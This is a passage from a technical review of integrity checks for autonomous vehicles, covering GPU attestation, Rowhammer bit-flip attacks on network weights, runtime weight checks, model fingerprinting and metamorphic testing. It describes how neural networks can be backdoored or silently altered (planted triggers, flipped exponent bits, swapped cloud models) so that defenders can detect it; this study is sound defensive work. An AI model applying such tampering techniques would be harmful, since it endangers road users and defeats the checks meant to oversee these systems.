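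For each point where the CPU program can launch a kernel, WarpGuard keeps a list of which kernels may start there and with which settings. It identifies a kernel by a digest of its instructions. The digest doesn't cover the network's weights, which are data, so they need a separate check.

Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the active threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time. WarpGuard therefore keeps one record per warp, which produces much less data than recording thousands of threads individually. When threads in a warp take different branches, WarpGuard records each branch separately.

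Lindenmeier and colleagues used a small Nvidia computer for robots to reproduce a known attack that redirects a GPU program to a function it should never call. WarpGuard detected the forbidden jump. The researchers did not test the replaced obstacle detector in the same way. Their prototype still requires a person to compare the launches with the lists, and it collects the CPU's path without checking it.

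The overhead depends on how much of the GPU's execution WarpGuard records. Recording only the functions that ran made eight neural networks 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. The image classifier ResNet-50 still processed 82 images per second, enough for a camera that records 30. Recording every block made the networks 15.5 to 120 times slower. The worst case was the object detector YOLOv3-Tiny, which processed 0.22 images per second, so a car at 50 km/h would travel 63 metres between results.

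Lindenmeier and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to the general-purpose tools that insert the recording instructions. Some CPUs can record their own execution path with less than 5% overhead, but Nvidia's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent. For now, block-level recording is more practical for investigating a suspect robot than for monitoring a moving car.

### Old evidence and late decisions

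Even a correct attestation verdict can be useless if the evidence is old or the decision comes too late. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos et al., 2026) studies an emergency vehicle that requests right of way at a traffic light. A roadside computer must decide on the request before the vehicle arrives. Since an intruder could tamper with this computer too, another component attests it at regular intervals.

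Permission requires valid evidence, fresh evidence and a timely decision. Let t_a be the time at which the attestation system generated the evidence, t_r the time of the request and t_d the time of the decision. If the vehicle is at distance d and travels at speed v, the time available is D = d/v. Two margins show how much time is left:

response margin: M_R = D − (t_d − t_r)

freshness margin: M_F = F_max − (t_d − t_a)

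F_max is the greatest acceptable age of the evidence. The roadside computer grants permission only if the integrity check has passed and neither margin is negative. There are four possible outcomes:

```
if the integrity check did not pass:   DENY-INTEGRITY
otherwise, if M_F is negative:         DENY-STALE
otherwise, if M_R is negative:         DENY-LATE
otherwise:                             PERMIT
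```

In their experiment, Nikou and colleagues set F_max equal to D. If an ambulance is 100 metres away and approaching at 20 metres per second, D is 5 seconds. A decision that takes 0.4 seconds leaves a response margin of 4.6 seconds. But if the evidence is 6 seconds old when the decision is made, the freshness margin is 5 − 6 = −1 second, and the outcome is DENY-STALE. A conventional check that looks only at the latest verdict would grant permission. If the evidence is 2.4 seconds old, the freshness margin is 2.6 seconds and the ambulance gets a green light.

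Periodic evidence always dates from before the request, so by the time a decision is made, the evidence is at least as old as the time the decision took. If a decision takes 5.5 seconds, the evidence is at least 5.5 seconds old, and the outcome under this policy is DENY-STALE even though the decision was also late. DENY-LATE can occur only if F_max is greater than D or if the system collects new evidence after the request.

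It is also debatable whether F_max should depend on the ambulance. Under this policy, evidence that is 6 seconds old is too old when the ambulance is 100 metres away but acceptable at 150 metres, where D is 7.5 seconds. The extra distance does not make tampering with the roadside computer in the meantime any less likely. Nikou and colleagues call the rule a policy choice and accept a fixed limit as an alternative.

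The test platform combined real security hardware with the driving simulator CARLA, which supplied the vehicle's distance and speed. An ESP32 microcontroller acted as the vehicle's onboard unit, and a Linux computer with a TPM acted as the roadside computer. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture measured the roadside computer's files, and the program Keylime compared the measurements with a policy. In 50 trials, the whole exchange took 423 milliseconds on average, and 95% of trials finished within about 559 milliseconds.

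Nikou and colleagues then examined 60 combinations of distance (20 to 150 metres), speed (50 to 110 km/h) and evidence age at the time of the request (up to 2 seconds). A model that assumed instant decisions and perfectly fresh evidence admitted all 60. The model based on the measured hardware admitted a combination only if at least 95% of the measured decision times satisfied the contract. It admitted 46 combinations (76.7%) and rejected the other 14, all because the evidence was too old.

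The share of three quarters depends on which distances and speeds they chose. Their formula for the shortest workable distance is more useful to someone who has to install such a system:

d_min = v × (Q + A)

Q is the decision time that covers 95% of cases, 0.559 seconds, and A is the age of the evidence at the time of the request. At 110 km/h, the vehicle has to send its request at least 17 metres away if the evidence is new, 78 metres if it is 2 seconds old and 323 metres if it is 10 seconds old. Keylime's settings on the test platform allowed gaps of up to 10 seconds between attestations. With a 10-second interval, the number of workable combinations fell to 24. With the interval back at 2 seconds but every decision taking five times as long, 27 combinations were workable.

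These distances are optimistic because the traffic light also needs time to change safely. An intruder could reduce the margins further by flooding the network with messages. In seven trials with heavy network traffic, the average exchange took 27% longer, although Nikou and colleagues consider seven trials too few to establish the size of the effect.

### The trusted component

All these checks assume that some part of the machine has not been compromised. An intruder who controls the program that measures the software and can use the signing key can sign the expected digest together with the verifier's new challenge. The signature is valid, the challenge is current and the digest matches, so the verifier accepts the compromised machine.

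In Nikou and colleagues' design, the onboard unit's firmware computes its own digest and sends it to the roadside computer, so altered firmware can simply send the digest of the original. They use this check to admit registered devices and do not claim that it proves a device's identity.

Their roadside computer has a different weakness. The TPM protects the measurements, but Keylime and the program that makes the decision run on the same computer, so an intruder who takes it over can ignore a failed verdict and grant permission. To prevent this, Nikou and colleagues suggest moving the verifier to a separate machine or having the traffic light's controller obtain the verdict independently. The equivalent in a car would be a brake controller that requires proof of the arbiter's integrity before accepting its commands.

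These checks differ greatly in how much software must be trusted. ENOLA's measuring program has only 307 lines of C and assembly code, but it also relies on secure boot, correctly configured memory protection and safe storage for its keys. The device and the verifier share these keys, so someone who steals them from either one can forge reports. WarpGuard requires trust in the entire operating system and the GPU's drivers. It also keeps part of its record in GPU memory, where a hijacked GPU program might erase the evidence before the CPU collects it.

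The verifier also needs accurate reference information. If its control-flow graph lacks a legitimate jump, the verifier will reject an uncompromised machine. If the graph includes jumps that the program should never make, an intruder may be able to use them. If a manufacturer adds the wrong digest to its list of acceptable software, every verifier that uses the list will accept the software with that digest.

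DIAT, ENOLA and RunPBA do not guarantee protection against physical attacks. This is a reasonable limit for a drone in the air, but a privately owned car, like a set-top box, needs a trusted component whose hardware resists tampering by the car's owner.

### Unmodified and correct

A manufacturer can sign a program that contains a bug, such as the missing length check in the drone's radio code. Control-flow attestation may detect someone exploiting the bug, but engineers need evidence about the program's behaviour to show that the bug is absent.

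Tests provide some of this evidence, but they cover only the inputs that somebody tries. A formal proof can show that a program has a stated property for every input within stated limits. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

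The proofs cover 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

Nobody has to trust the AI model that wrote the proofs, because a small, verified program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*. This proof checker becomes another trusted component, but it can run at the factory, so the car doesn't need to carry it.

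A hash can show that a proof about compiled code applies to the installed copy. Suppose engineers prove that a particular compiled file never writes outside its permitted memory. If the file in the car has the same digest, it is the same file, so the proof applies to it too. A proof about source code would leave open whether the compiler had introduced an error. Proving the same property for the drone's compiled radio code would rule out the attack in which an overlong message overwrites a return address, so the drone would not need to detect that attack in flight.

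The proof covers only the property that the engineers stated. An arbiter that never brakes could still be free of software crashes and memory errors. To prove that it brakes for pedestrians, the engineers would have to define exactly when it should brake and how hard, and the proof would still assume that the classifier had reported the pedestrian. A proof also relies on its model of the hardware, so a memory chip that flips a bit during the drive can break the guarantee. When the manufacturer releases an update, the digest changes and the engineers have to check the proof again for the new file.

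## Whether a learned module can be checked like code

A learned module's weights are numbers in a file, which a manufacturer can hash and sign just as it signs the arbiter. If the weights stay frozen between authorised updates, a signature protects them as well as it protects code. This is a serious objection to giving learned modules a separate check.

A hash of the weight file can detect changes that a behavioural test would miss. If an intruder reprograms a vehicle's vision system so that the vehicle crashes into one particular building, tests on stored traffic scenes will probably not reveal the change, but a hash check will at the next start. The hash check also doesn't require anyone to choose test scenes or decide how large an error is acceptable.

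Waymo's robotaxis probably don't need the exemption that Jantz and Seltzer made for modules that keep learning. The company reviews safety before each release, which implies that the weights stay frozen between releases. Other companies' cars and robots may work differently, so whether the exemption is needed depends on the machine and sometimes on the individual part.

### Four borderline cases

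A frozen object detector is the simplest case, but the signature has to cover everything that determines its output. This includes the class names and the confidence threshold, as in the QCar's digest. If the car converts the weights to a more compact number format during installation, it also needs a digest of the converted file, because that is the file it will use.

A signed update does not make a network dynamic. If a manufacturer replaces the detector every month, the digest changes with each release, but the manufacturer knows the new digest in advance and signs it. Between updates, a mismatch means the same as it would for the arbiter. The manufacturer still has to test each release before signing it.

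A frozen network with a small adaptive layer on top is harder to check. Suppose the frozen part has 50 million weights and the final layer, which adjusts itself to local conditions, has 2,000. A hash can cover 99.996% of the weights, but the remaining 0.004% may determine what the car does. If the frozen part gives an object a pedestrian feature of 0.9 and the final layer multiplies it by a weight of 0.8, the score is 0.72, which is above a threshold of 0.5, so the car recognises a pedestrian. If that weight drifts to 0.5, the score falls to 0.45 and the car no longer recognises the pedestrian.

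The same problem can arise without a neural network. A brake controller might compensate for worn pads by multiplying the requested pressure by a learned factor. If that factor were 0.3, the brakes would be dangerously weak even if the controller's code carried a valid signature. Engine controllers have long stored similar corrections, called fuel trims, for the amount of fuel they inject.

Whether a hash can check a part therefore depends on whether the part changes in use. A hash can detect tampering with a frozen neural network, but not with a single number that an otherwise fixed program keeps updating as it learns.

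### Memory faults after loading

A hash taken when the car loads its weights checks them only at that moment. The weights then stay in memory for hours, where a fault or an attack can change them without changing the file.

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in tightly packed rows. Reading some rows very rapidly can make charge leak in neighbouring rows and flip their bits, an effect known as Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first such flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. The researchers found eight flips in the four sections of memory they examined.

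They then used four of these flips against five image classifiers. One flip reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, and another reduced it to 0.02%. These are the worst results from 50 attempts, each with the flip in a different weight, but eight attempts were enough to destroy almost all of the five networks' accuracy on average. The other two flips had almost no effect.

The difference comes from the position of the flipped bit. The classifiers stored each weight as a 16-bit number with the value

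w = ±2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

where e is a five-bit exponent and f is a ten-bit fraction. Flipping the highest bit of e from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277 and swamps everything else that its unit adds up. The two harmless flips were in f and changed the weight by about 6% at most.

The attack requires an intruder who can run programs on the same graphics card as the victim, as customers of some cloud services can. A similar situation could arise in a car if an entertainment app shared a graphics processor and its memory with the object detector. Lin and colleagues did not test vehicle hardware, and they found no bit flips on two other Nvidia cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080.

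The remedy was to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data. On these cards it can repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. It slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Nvidia recommended ECC for a range of products, including Jetson, its line of small computers for robots and other machines.

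A year later, a stronger attack, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), overcame this protection, producing up to 23,500 times as many flips per gigabyte as the earlier attack. Across four models of workstation card, it produced 387 double flips, which ECC could detect but not repair, and two triple flips, which ECC could not detect. After a triple flip, ECC may "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error.

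Detection does not always prevent harm either. On an A6000 with ECC enabled, programs could keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the card stopped them. The card then needed a reset, and a car that relied on it would lose its object detector until the reset was complete.

OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, therefore advises its members not to treat ECC as a complete remedy. It recommends also using hardware that limits which parts of the host computer's memory the graphics card can access. A full solution needs new memory hardware, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

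### Checking weights while the network runs

The car could also hash the weights again during the drive. Hashing all of them for every camera frame would take too long on most machines, but the car could hash a portion per frame. If a network has 100 megabytes of weights and the car hashes one megabyte per frame at 30 frames per second, hashing all the weights takes 3.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car could travel 46 metres before it detected a changed weight.

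Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, wanted to check every weight each time the processor fetched it from memory. They considered standard checks such as the hash function MD5 too slow for this and designed a much simpler one. It divides the weights, stored as whole numbers from −128 to 127, into groups. For each group it adds up the weights and reduces the sum M to two bits:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

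S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For the weights 5, −12, 20 and 7, M is 20 and both signature bits are 0. If the highest bit of the first weight flips, 5 becomes −123 and M falls to −108. Both signature bits are then 1, so they no longer match the stored signature.

If the highest bit of the second weight also flips, −12 becomes 116, M returns to 20 and the signature matches again. To make such cancellations hard to arrange, the system uses a secret key to choose which weights to negate before adding them. It also groups weights that lie far apart in memory.

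The check is designed to detect large changes because the attack that Li and colleagues studied nearly always flips the highest bit of a weight. If 5 became 7 in the example, M would be 22 and the signature would not change. A matching signature is therefore much weaker evidence that the weights are identical to the released ones than a matching cryptographic hash would be.

In tests on the image classifier ResNet-18, ten chosen flips reduced accuracy from 69.79% to 0.18%. The check detected 9.6 of the ten on average and set every weight in the affected groups to zero. Accuracy recovered to 66.33% with groups of 128 weights and to 60.69% with groups of 512. Most weights are already close to zero, so zeroing a few groups does limited damage. In simulation, the check added less than 1% to the running time.

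Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, used a short hash instead of a sum and applied it only to the layers where a flip would do the most damage. The hash processes a layer's weights one byte at a time:

h_i = T[h_(i−1) ⊕ x_i]

Here x_i is the next byte, ⊕ combines two bytes bit by bit, and T is a shuffled table of the numbers from 0 to 255. If only one byte has changed, the final result is always different. If several have changed, a later change has a 1 in 256 chance of cancelling an earlier one. The system reads the weights in a secret order, so an attacker cannot work out which changes would cancel.

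Javaheripi and Koushanfar attacked six image classifiers 50 times each. Their detection system caught every attack after hashing between one and five layers per network, with no false alarms. For MobileNetV2, the hashing took 0.1 milliseconds, while the network took 182 milliseconds to process its input on the graphics processor of a small embedded computer.

The perfect score depends on the attacker choosing the sensitive layers. MobileNetV2 has 53 layers and the system hashed five of them, so it would miss a flip in any of the other 48. The attack in the experiments targeted the most damaging bits, whether or not they were in hashed layers. An attacker who knew which layers the system checked could flip bits in the unhashed layers instead, with less damage per flip.

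Memory faults can also affect the code that runs the network. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in a widely used mathematical library, one at a time, while ResNet-50 was classifying images. Only 85 of the changes reduced its accuracy, and another 148 made the program crash or hang. A check that covers only the weights would miss all of these changes. The boot-time check would miss them too, even though this code is static, because the file on disk would be intact.

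### Watching the activity of each layer

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding counters to the chip that runs the network, to detect the effects of changed weights without reading the weights. For each layer, the counters record statistics about the outputs of its units, such as their average, how widely they vary and how many are close to zero. A small learned detector compares these statistics with a stored profile of the intact network to determine whether the weights have changed.

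Across three attack methods, the average detection accuracy was 91% to 93% for three image classifiers. Accuracy was 95% to 98% for bit flips in a weight's exponent, which can change the weight enormously, but only 70% to 75% for flips in the fraction. The system missed 15% to 20% of the fraction flips, which usually do less damage.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle in a car. In the tests with eight random flips, the false alarm rate was 2.9%. At that rate, a detector that judged every frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera would raise about 50 false alarms a minute. The car could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but this would delay its response to a real fault and would not help if a harmless condition kept triggering alarms. Snow or an unfamiliar city might also change the statistics of an intact network. Rahaman and colleagues leave the effect of such harmless changes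 for future work.

Rahaman and colleagues estimate that the system would add less than 3% to energy use, less than 4% to chip area and about 10% to processing time. With only 20 counters, the added time falls to about 6%, with a detection accuracy of 93.6%. However, the accuracy figures come from a combination of three machine-learning methods running as software on a workstation card, while the overhead figures come from a design for a much smaller neural network on the chip. They do not report separately how well the smaller network detects flips.

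When the detector raises an alarm, the system identifies the layers with the most unusual activity and looks for extreme weights in them. It calculates how far each weight w lies from the layer's normal average μ, relative to the normal spread σ:

z = (w − μ)/σ

If z is too large in either direction, the system resets the weight to μ. After 15 flips had reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, resetting weights this way restored accuracy to 67.4%.

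The repair worked much less well when an attack reversed the signs of large weights. In another test, 100 such flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.1% to 29.3%, and the repair raised it only to 46.9%. Rahaman and colleagues explain that the average is no substitute for the original value. A rule that removes a flipped weight would also remove genuine weights of the same size. For example, if μ is 0 and σ is 0.05, a genuine weight of 0.15 has a z of 3, which becomes −3 after a sign flip.

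A repaired network also differs from the one the manufacturer tested and signed. For a car with frozen weights, reloading the signed file is safer than estimating the original weights, as long as something else can control the car in the meantime. Javaheripi and Koushanfar recommend reloading after an alarm.

BARE-AI's detector, which monitors a larger neural network, is itself a learned module with frozen parameters. Rahaman and colleagues suggest protecting it by regularly comparing an ordinary hash of those parameters with a digest in protected storage.

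### What a car can sign when a module keeps learning

None of these methods transfers easily to a module that learns in use. Every change to the weights would invalidate the stored signatures of RADAR and HASHTAG, and BARE-AI's profile would gradually become outdated. But parts of such a module stay fixed. The program that adjusts the weights is static code, and so are the rules that determine which data the module may learn from. The default weights are also fixed, and in Jantz and Seltzer's design only a secure update can change them.

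Even learned weights stay fixed between updates. Suppose a car learns overnight from the previous day's driving. After the update, the trusted component can compute a new digest of the weights, and the car can check them against it throughout the following day. If an intruder edits the weights at noon, the next check detects the change. This method works less well the more often the module learns, and it hardly works at all for a controller that adjusts itself many times per second.

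A signed log can connect the current weights to the default ones. Let W₀ be the default weights, W_k the weights after update k, and D_k the data used for that update. The log starts with L₀ = H(W₀), and each update adds

L_k = H(L_(k−1) ‖ H(D_k) ‖ H(W_k))

The trusted component signs each new value. As with the register in measured boot, changing or removing an earlier entry changes every later value. An inspector who has the data can rerun the learning program from W₀ and check whether it produces W_k. This would reveal an update that did not come from the recorded data.

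Repeating the learning in this way requires storing the raw sensor data, which comes to 600 gigabytes a minute at the 10 gigabytes per second of the patent's example car. The arithmetic must also give identical results every time. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can change the rounding and therefore the digest. Keeping only the weights and digests takes less storage, but then an inspector can confirm the order of the updates and not whether the learning program produced them.

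The trusted component can also limit how far the weights may move, for example by rejecting any update that takes a weight more than r from its default value. For a single unit with inputs x₁ to x_n, the weighted sum can then change by at most

r × (|x₁| + … + |x_n|)

With 100 inputs between 0 and 1 and an r of 0.01, the sum can change by up to 1. If a change of 0.4 is enough to alter the unit's decision, r would have to be below 0.004 to prevent it, which might leave the module unable to learn anything useful. In a network with many layers, the possible changes build up across layers and weaken the guarantee further.

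The limit has to apply to the distance from the default weights. If it applied only to each update, a weight that moved by 0.001 every night could be 0.365 away from its default after a year.

A module can satisfy all these requirements and still learn an unsafe habit from its owner. In Jantz and Seltzer's scheme, a failed behavioural test can trigger a reset to the default weights. The module then starts learning again, and if it has the same owner, it might well pick up the same habit.

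### NASA's adaptive F-15

In the 2000s, NASA used a modified F-15 fighter to test neural networks that learned during flight, with the aim of helping a pilot control a damaged aircraft. A conventional controller calculated commands for the control surfaces, and the networks added corrections when the aircraft did not respond as expected. The networks' weights changed during the flight, so a digest of them computed before take-off would have become invalid.

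In one series of tests, the system simulated a failure by holding one horizontal tail surface still. This made the aircraft roll when the pilot only wanted to raise or lower the nose. Pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft, with the learning on and off, and could return to the standard flight controls if necessary.

NASA reported in 2007 that learning generally improved the aircraft's response when the pilot raised or lowered the nose, but also tended to make the aircraft rock from side to side as the pilot tried to correct its roll. Nobody had tampered with the software, and the networks were adapting as their designers intended. A signature on the learning program would have been valid throughout, and it took test flights to reveal the problem.

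## Testing a learned module with stored inputs

A car can test its learned modules every morning by running them on stored inputs and checking the outputs. Engineers may use this test to find out whether a module is still the one the manufacturer released, or whether it behaves acceptably regardless of any changes to its weights.

A stored picture of a stop sign can be used in both an identity test and an acceptability test. To pass the identity test, the module must give exactly the output that the released module gave, even if that output was slightly wrong. To pass the acceptability test, it can give any output within the acceptance range. However, the best pictures for an identity test are those whose outputs change when the weights change even slightly, and these are often not the scenes that matter most on the road.

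### Inputs that expose a changed weight

Suppose a module has only one weight and computes f(x) = wx. If someone changes w from 1.00 to 1.01, the output for an input of 1 shifts by 0.01, which rounding might hide. For an input of 100, the output shifts by 1. A test with a large input is therefore better at detecting small changes in this weight.

A real network has millions of weights, and the tester does not know which of them will change. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, turned the choice of input into an optimisation problem. They measured the sensitivity of an input x as

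S(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂fᵢ/∂wⱼ)²

Here fᵢ is one of the network's outputs and wⱼ is one of its weights. Each derivative is the rate at which an output changes with a weight, and squaring keeps positive and negative rates from cancelling. With a single weight, the derivative is x, so S is 1 for an input of 1 and 10,000 for an input of 100.

Their program starts with an ordinary photograph and calculates how to adjust each pixel to increase S. It changes the pixels slightly and repeats the calculation, keeping every pixel within the valid range of 0 to 255 and stopping before the picture differs too much from the original. The result, called a sensitive sample, looks like an ordinary photograph with slight blemishes. He and colleagues included only the last layer's weights in S because all the attacks they knew of changed that layer.

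Even a sensitive sample can miss changes to some weights. If a unit outputs zero for a particular picture, changing the weights that multiply that output has no effect. The program therefore generates 100 candidates and picks a few that together activate as many units as possible. It starts with the candidate that activates the most units, then repeatedly adds the one that activates the most units not yet covered. If three candidates activate units {1, 2, 3, 4}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6}, it picks the first and then the third, because the second would add only unit 5.

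In a face recogniser, ten pictures chosen in this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 units. An intruder who changed only the weights leading from the other 800 would leave the outputs for all ten pictures practically unchanged.

He and colleagues tested the pictures, together called the network's fingerprint, on networks they had altered in several ways. One altered face recogniser misidentified anyone who wore a particular pair of glasses. Two altered sign recognisers misread stop signs but still read other signs correctly. In another case, they compressed the weights from 32 bits to 8, as a cloud company might do to save money. They counted a change as detected if the label of at least one picture changed.

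| Change to the network | Detected with 1 picture | 2 pictures | 3 pictures | 5 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses cause misidentification | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign receives any wrong label | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Stop sign becomes "100 km/h" | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights compressed | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

Testing with two ordinary photographs detected the second change only 10.6% of the time. The main result, a detection rate above 99% with fewer than ten pictures, applies to the four changes in the table. When He and colleagues added random noise to 1% of the weights in a very small network, the detection rate was above 95%.

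The method was designed for companies that run their networks on a cloud provider's computers. A dishonest provider could return the hash of the original weights while running a cheaper copy. A carmaker faces a similar problem if it buys a sealed camera whose supplier does not let the car read the detector's weights. Somebody with access to the weights still has to prepare the test pictures. *Michscan* (2025), which describes a check based on a network's power consumption, makes this point about an earlier method whose tests need only the network's outputs. A garage could run such a test itself, but the model's owner would have to supply the inputs.

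### Newer fingerprints

Later methods look for pictures that a classifier scores almost equally for two or more labels. If a picture scores 0.501 for "stop sign" and 0.499 for "speed limit", a tiny change in the weights can reverse the order. Such a picture lies near a decision boundary, the dividing line between two labels. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) uses pictures near points where several boundaries meet. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses places where the boundary is steep, so that the scores react strongly to tampering.

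Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, compared five fingerprinting methods on nine combinations of image classifier and dataset. They made 30 altered copies of each classifier, through changes such as flipped bits, compression and planted triggers. On average, an alteration changed the label of 49.4% of the steep-boundary pictures, 45.8% of those near intersecting boundaries, 13.0% of those from the 2018 method and 7.1% of ordinary photographs.

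If each picture had an independent 13% chance of revealing an alteration, ten pictures would have about a 75% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.87¹⁰). If the chance per picture were 49.4%, ten pictures would have a 99.9% chance. The real figures are probably lower, because some alterations change many labels and others change hardly any.

He and colleagues report no false alarms, since an unchanged network gives the same output every time. But the output may differ if the car runs the network on different hardware from the manufacturer's. A small difference in rounding could change the label of a picture that lies almost exactly on a boundary, even though the weights are intact.

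*ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) extend fingerprinting to large language models. Their output is often partly random, so one differing answer is weak evidence of a change. A tester could ask the same question many times and compare how often each answer appears with the intact model's frequencies. If the intact model outputs "cyclist" in 90 of 100 runs, a later count of 88 would be unremarkable, but 40 would be strong evidence of a change.

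He et al. acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish tampering from a legitimate update, so the manufacturer needs a new fingerprint for each release. A module that learns overnight may also fail the test the next morning even if no one has tampered with it.

### How wide to make the acceptance range

Suppose the module that computes wx turns a camera's raw estimate into a distance in metres, and the car adjusts w as the camera's mounting bends slightly with age. The released module has a w of 1, so it outputs 100 metres for an input of 100. If the test accepts outputs from 99 to 101 metres, it passes every w between 0.99 and 1.01. A car that correctly learns a w of 1.03 then fails. Accepting outputs from 95 to 105 metres would let that car pass, but would also pass a w of 1.04 set by an intruder.

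More generally, a range of ±τ around the original output accepts any weight change of up to τ/x. Allowing legitimate changes of up to r requires a τ of at least rx, so the test also accepts tampering of up to r. A more sensitive input does not help, because it magnifies both kinds of change equally. With an input of 1, the engineers would need a range of ±0.05 instead of ±5, but the test would accept the same weights.

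They can reduce the conflict by testing behaviour that learning should never affect. A car may learn from its owner how briskly to pull away from a traffic light, so the accepted range for that behaviour can be wide. The range can be narrow for stopping when a child is in the road, because the car should not learn to drive on.

The engineers can also base the range on how much error the rest of the car can tolerate. Suppose the arbiter brakes at full force when the reported distance to a pedestrian falls to 20 metres. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs 16.2 metres to stop. The detector may therefore overestimate the distance by up to 3.8 metres, less some margin for worn brakes. Underestimates only make the car brake early, so the engineers might accept a larger error in that direction. For a pedestrian at 20 metres, they might choose a range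 from 14 to 22 metres.

An intruder can still alter the module in ways that stay within this range. Such an alteration will not make the car hit the pedestrian in that scene at that speed, but it may do harm in scenes the engineers left out.

### Altered scenes and metamorphic relations

Engineers have to work out the acceptable output for every stored scene, but they can create further tests with much less work by altering a scene in a known way. Suppose a detector places a pedestrian 12 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right. If the engineers move the pedestrian's lidar points 2 metres to the left, the detector should now place the pedestrian 12 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left.

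A rule of this kind is called a metamorphic relation. If T is the alteration to the input x and U is the matching change in the output, the module m should satisfy

m(T(x)) ≈ U(m(x))

In the example, T and U both move the pedestrian 2 metres to the left. If T instead darkens the picture slightly, U leaves the output unchanged. Nobody needs to know where the pedestrian stood, so engineers can apply such rules to unlabelled recordings. The altered test vectors in Jantz and Seltzer's patent work similarly. Besides moving objects, the secure core can change their speed, direction or type, or add noise and shadows.

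The altered scene has to be physically plausible. A real pedestrian blocks the laser beams that would otherwise reach the wall behind. If the engineers move only the pedestrian's points, they leave a pedestrian-shaped hole at the old position and wall points visible through the pedestrian at the new one. A detector that fails because of the hole might work perfectly on the road. In a related case, researchers testing a drone in simulation rotated everything in the scene except the sun. In some orientations a shadow fell on the landing pad, and the drone had trouble landing. The unplanned shadow was a useful test because real landing pads have shadows too.

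Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, applied metamorphic relations to three neural networks that predict a steering angle from camera pictures. The networks had come second, third and sixth in a public competition. The researchers blurred, brightened, shifted and rotated the pictures, and added fog and rain with photo-editing software. None of these changes should affect the steering much, provided that the shifts and rotations are small. They counted an output as an error if it violated

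(θ − θ_t)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ is the human-labelled angle for the original picture, θ_t is the network's angle for the altered one, and MSE is the network's average squared error on the original pictures. The testers choose λ. If MSE is 0.04, a λ of 1 allows an error of 0.2 and a λ of 4 allows 0.4.

The number of reported errors depended heavily on this choice. For the simple alterations, Tian and colleagues counted 23,391 errors with λ = 1, 330 with λ = 5 and 3 with λ = 10, using the same networks and pictures each time. An engineer who sets an acceptance range for a car makes the same kind of choice, and cannot tell from the count alone which setting is right.

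With λ = 5, the total was 6,339 errors, including 4,448 from fog, 741 from rain and 820 from combinations of alterations that the program had chosen to activate additional units. One network made 4,112 of the fog errors. Tian and colleagues reviewed the results and judged 130 of the reported errors, about 2%, to be false alarms, although they describe this judgement as subjective. Since the program partly searched for difficult pictures, the total cannot be converted into a failure rate on the road. The networks controlled only steering, so the experiment could not show whether a car would have braked in time.

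The altered pictures were also useful for training. Tian and colleagues retrained one network with two thirds of its fog and rain pictures and tested it on the rest. Its average squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain.

In 2018, other researchers tested Apollo, software from the Chinese company Baidu that was already in use in cars. Apollo discards lidar points outside the drivable area before a neural network detects obstacles in the rest, so adding points outside that area should never make it miss an obstacle on the road. The researchers took 1,000 recorded frames, most with more than 100,000 points, and added ten random points outside the drivable area of each. Apollo then found fewer obstacles in 2.7% of the frames. With 100 extra points the share was 12.1%, and with 1,000 it was 33.5%. In one frame, adding ten points made Apollo miss a pedestrian. Baidu's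 engineers confirmed the error.

These percentages do not measure how often a car would overlook people. The researchers compared only the number of obstacles, so they missed cases in which a real obstacle vanished and a false one appeared. But some of the vanished obstacles may have been false detections. The researchers also left out Apollo's tracking stage, which might have retained a pedestrian detected in earlier frames. Still, the test showed that the software broke a rule that followed from its own specification, and nobody had to label any obstacles.

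A later project used more natural-looking alterations and found 181,547 inconsistent outputs from five lidar-based detectors. Retraining on the altered scenes made the detectors more robust.

Metamorphic relations cannot reveal an error that a module makes consistently. A detector that never recognises cyclists reports no cyclist before or after the cyclist moves 2 metres, so it satisfies the relation. The stored inputs therefore also need to include scenes with known answers.

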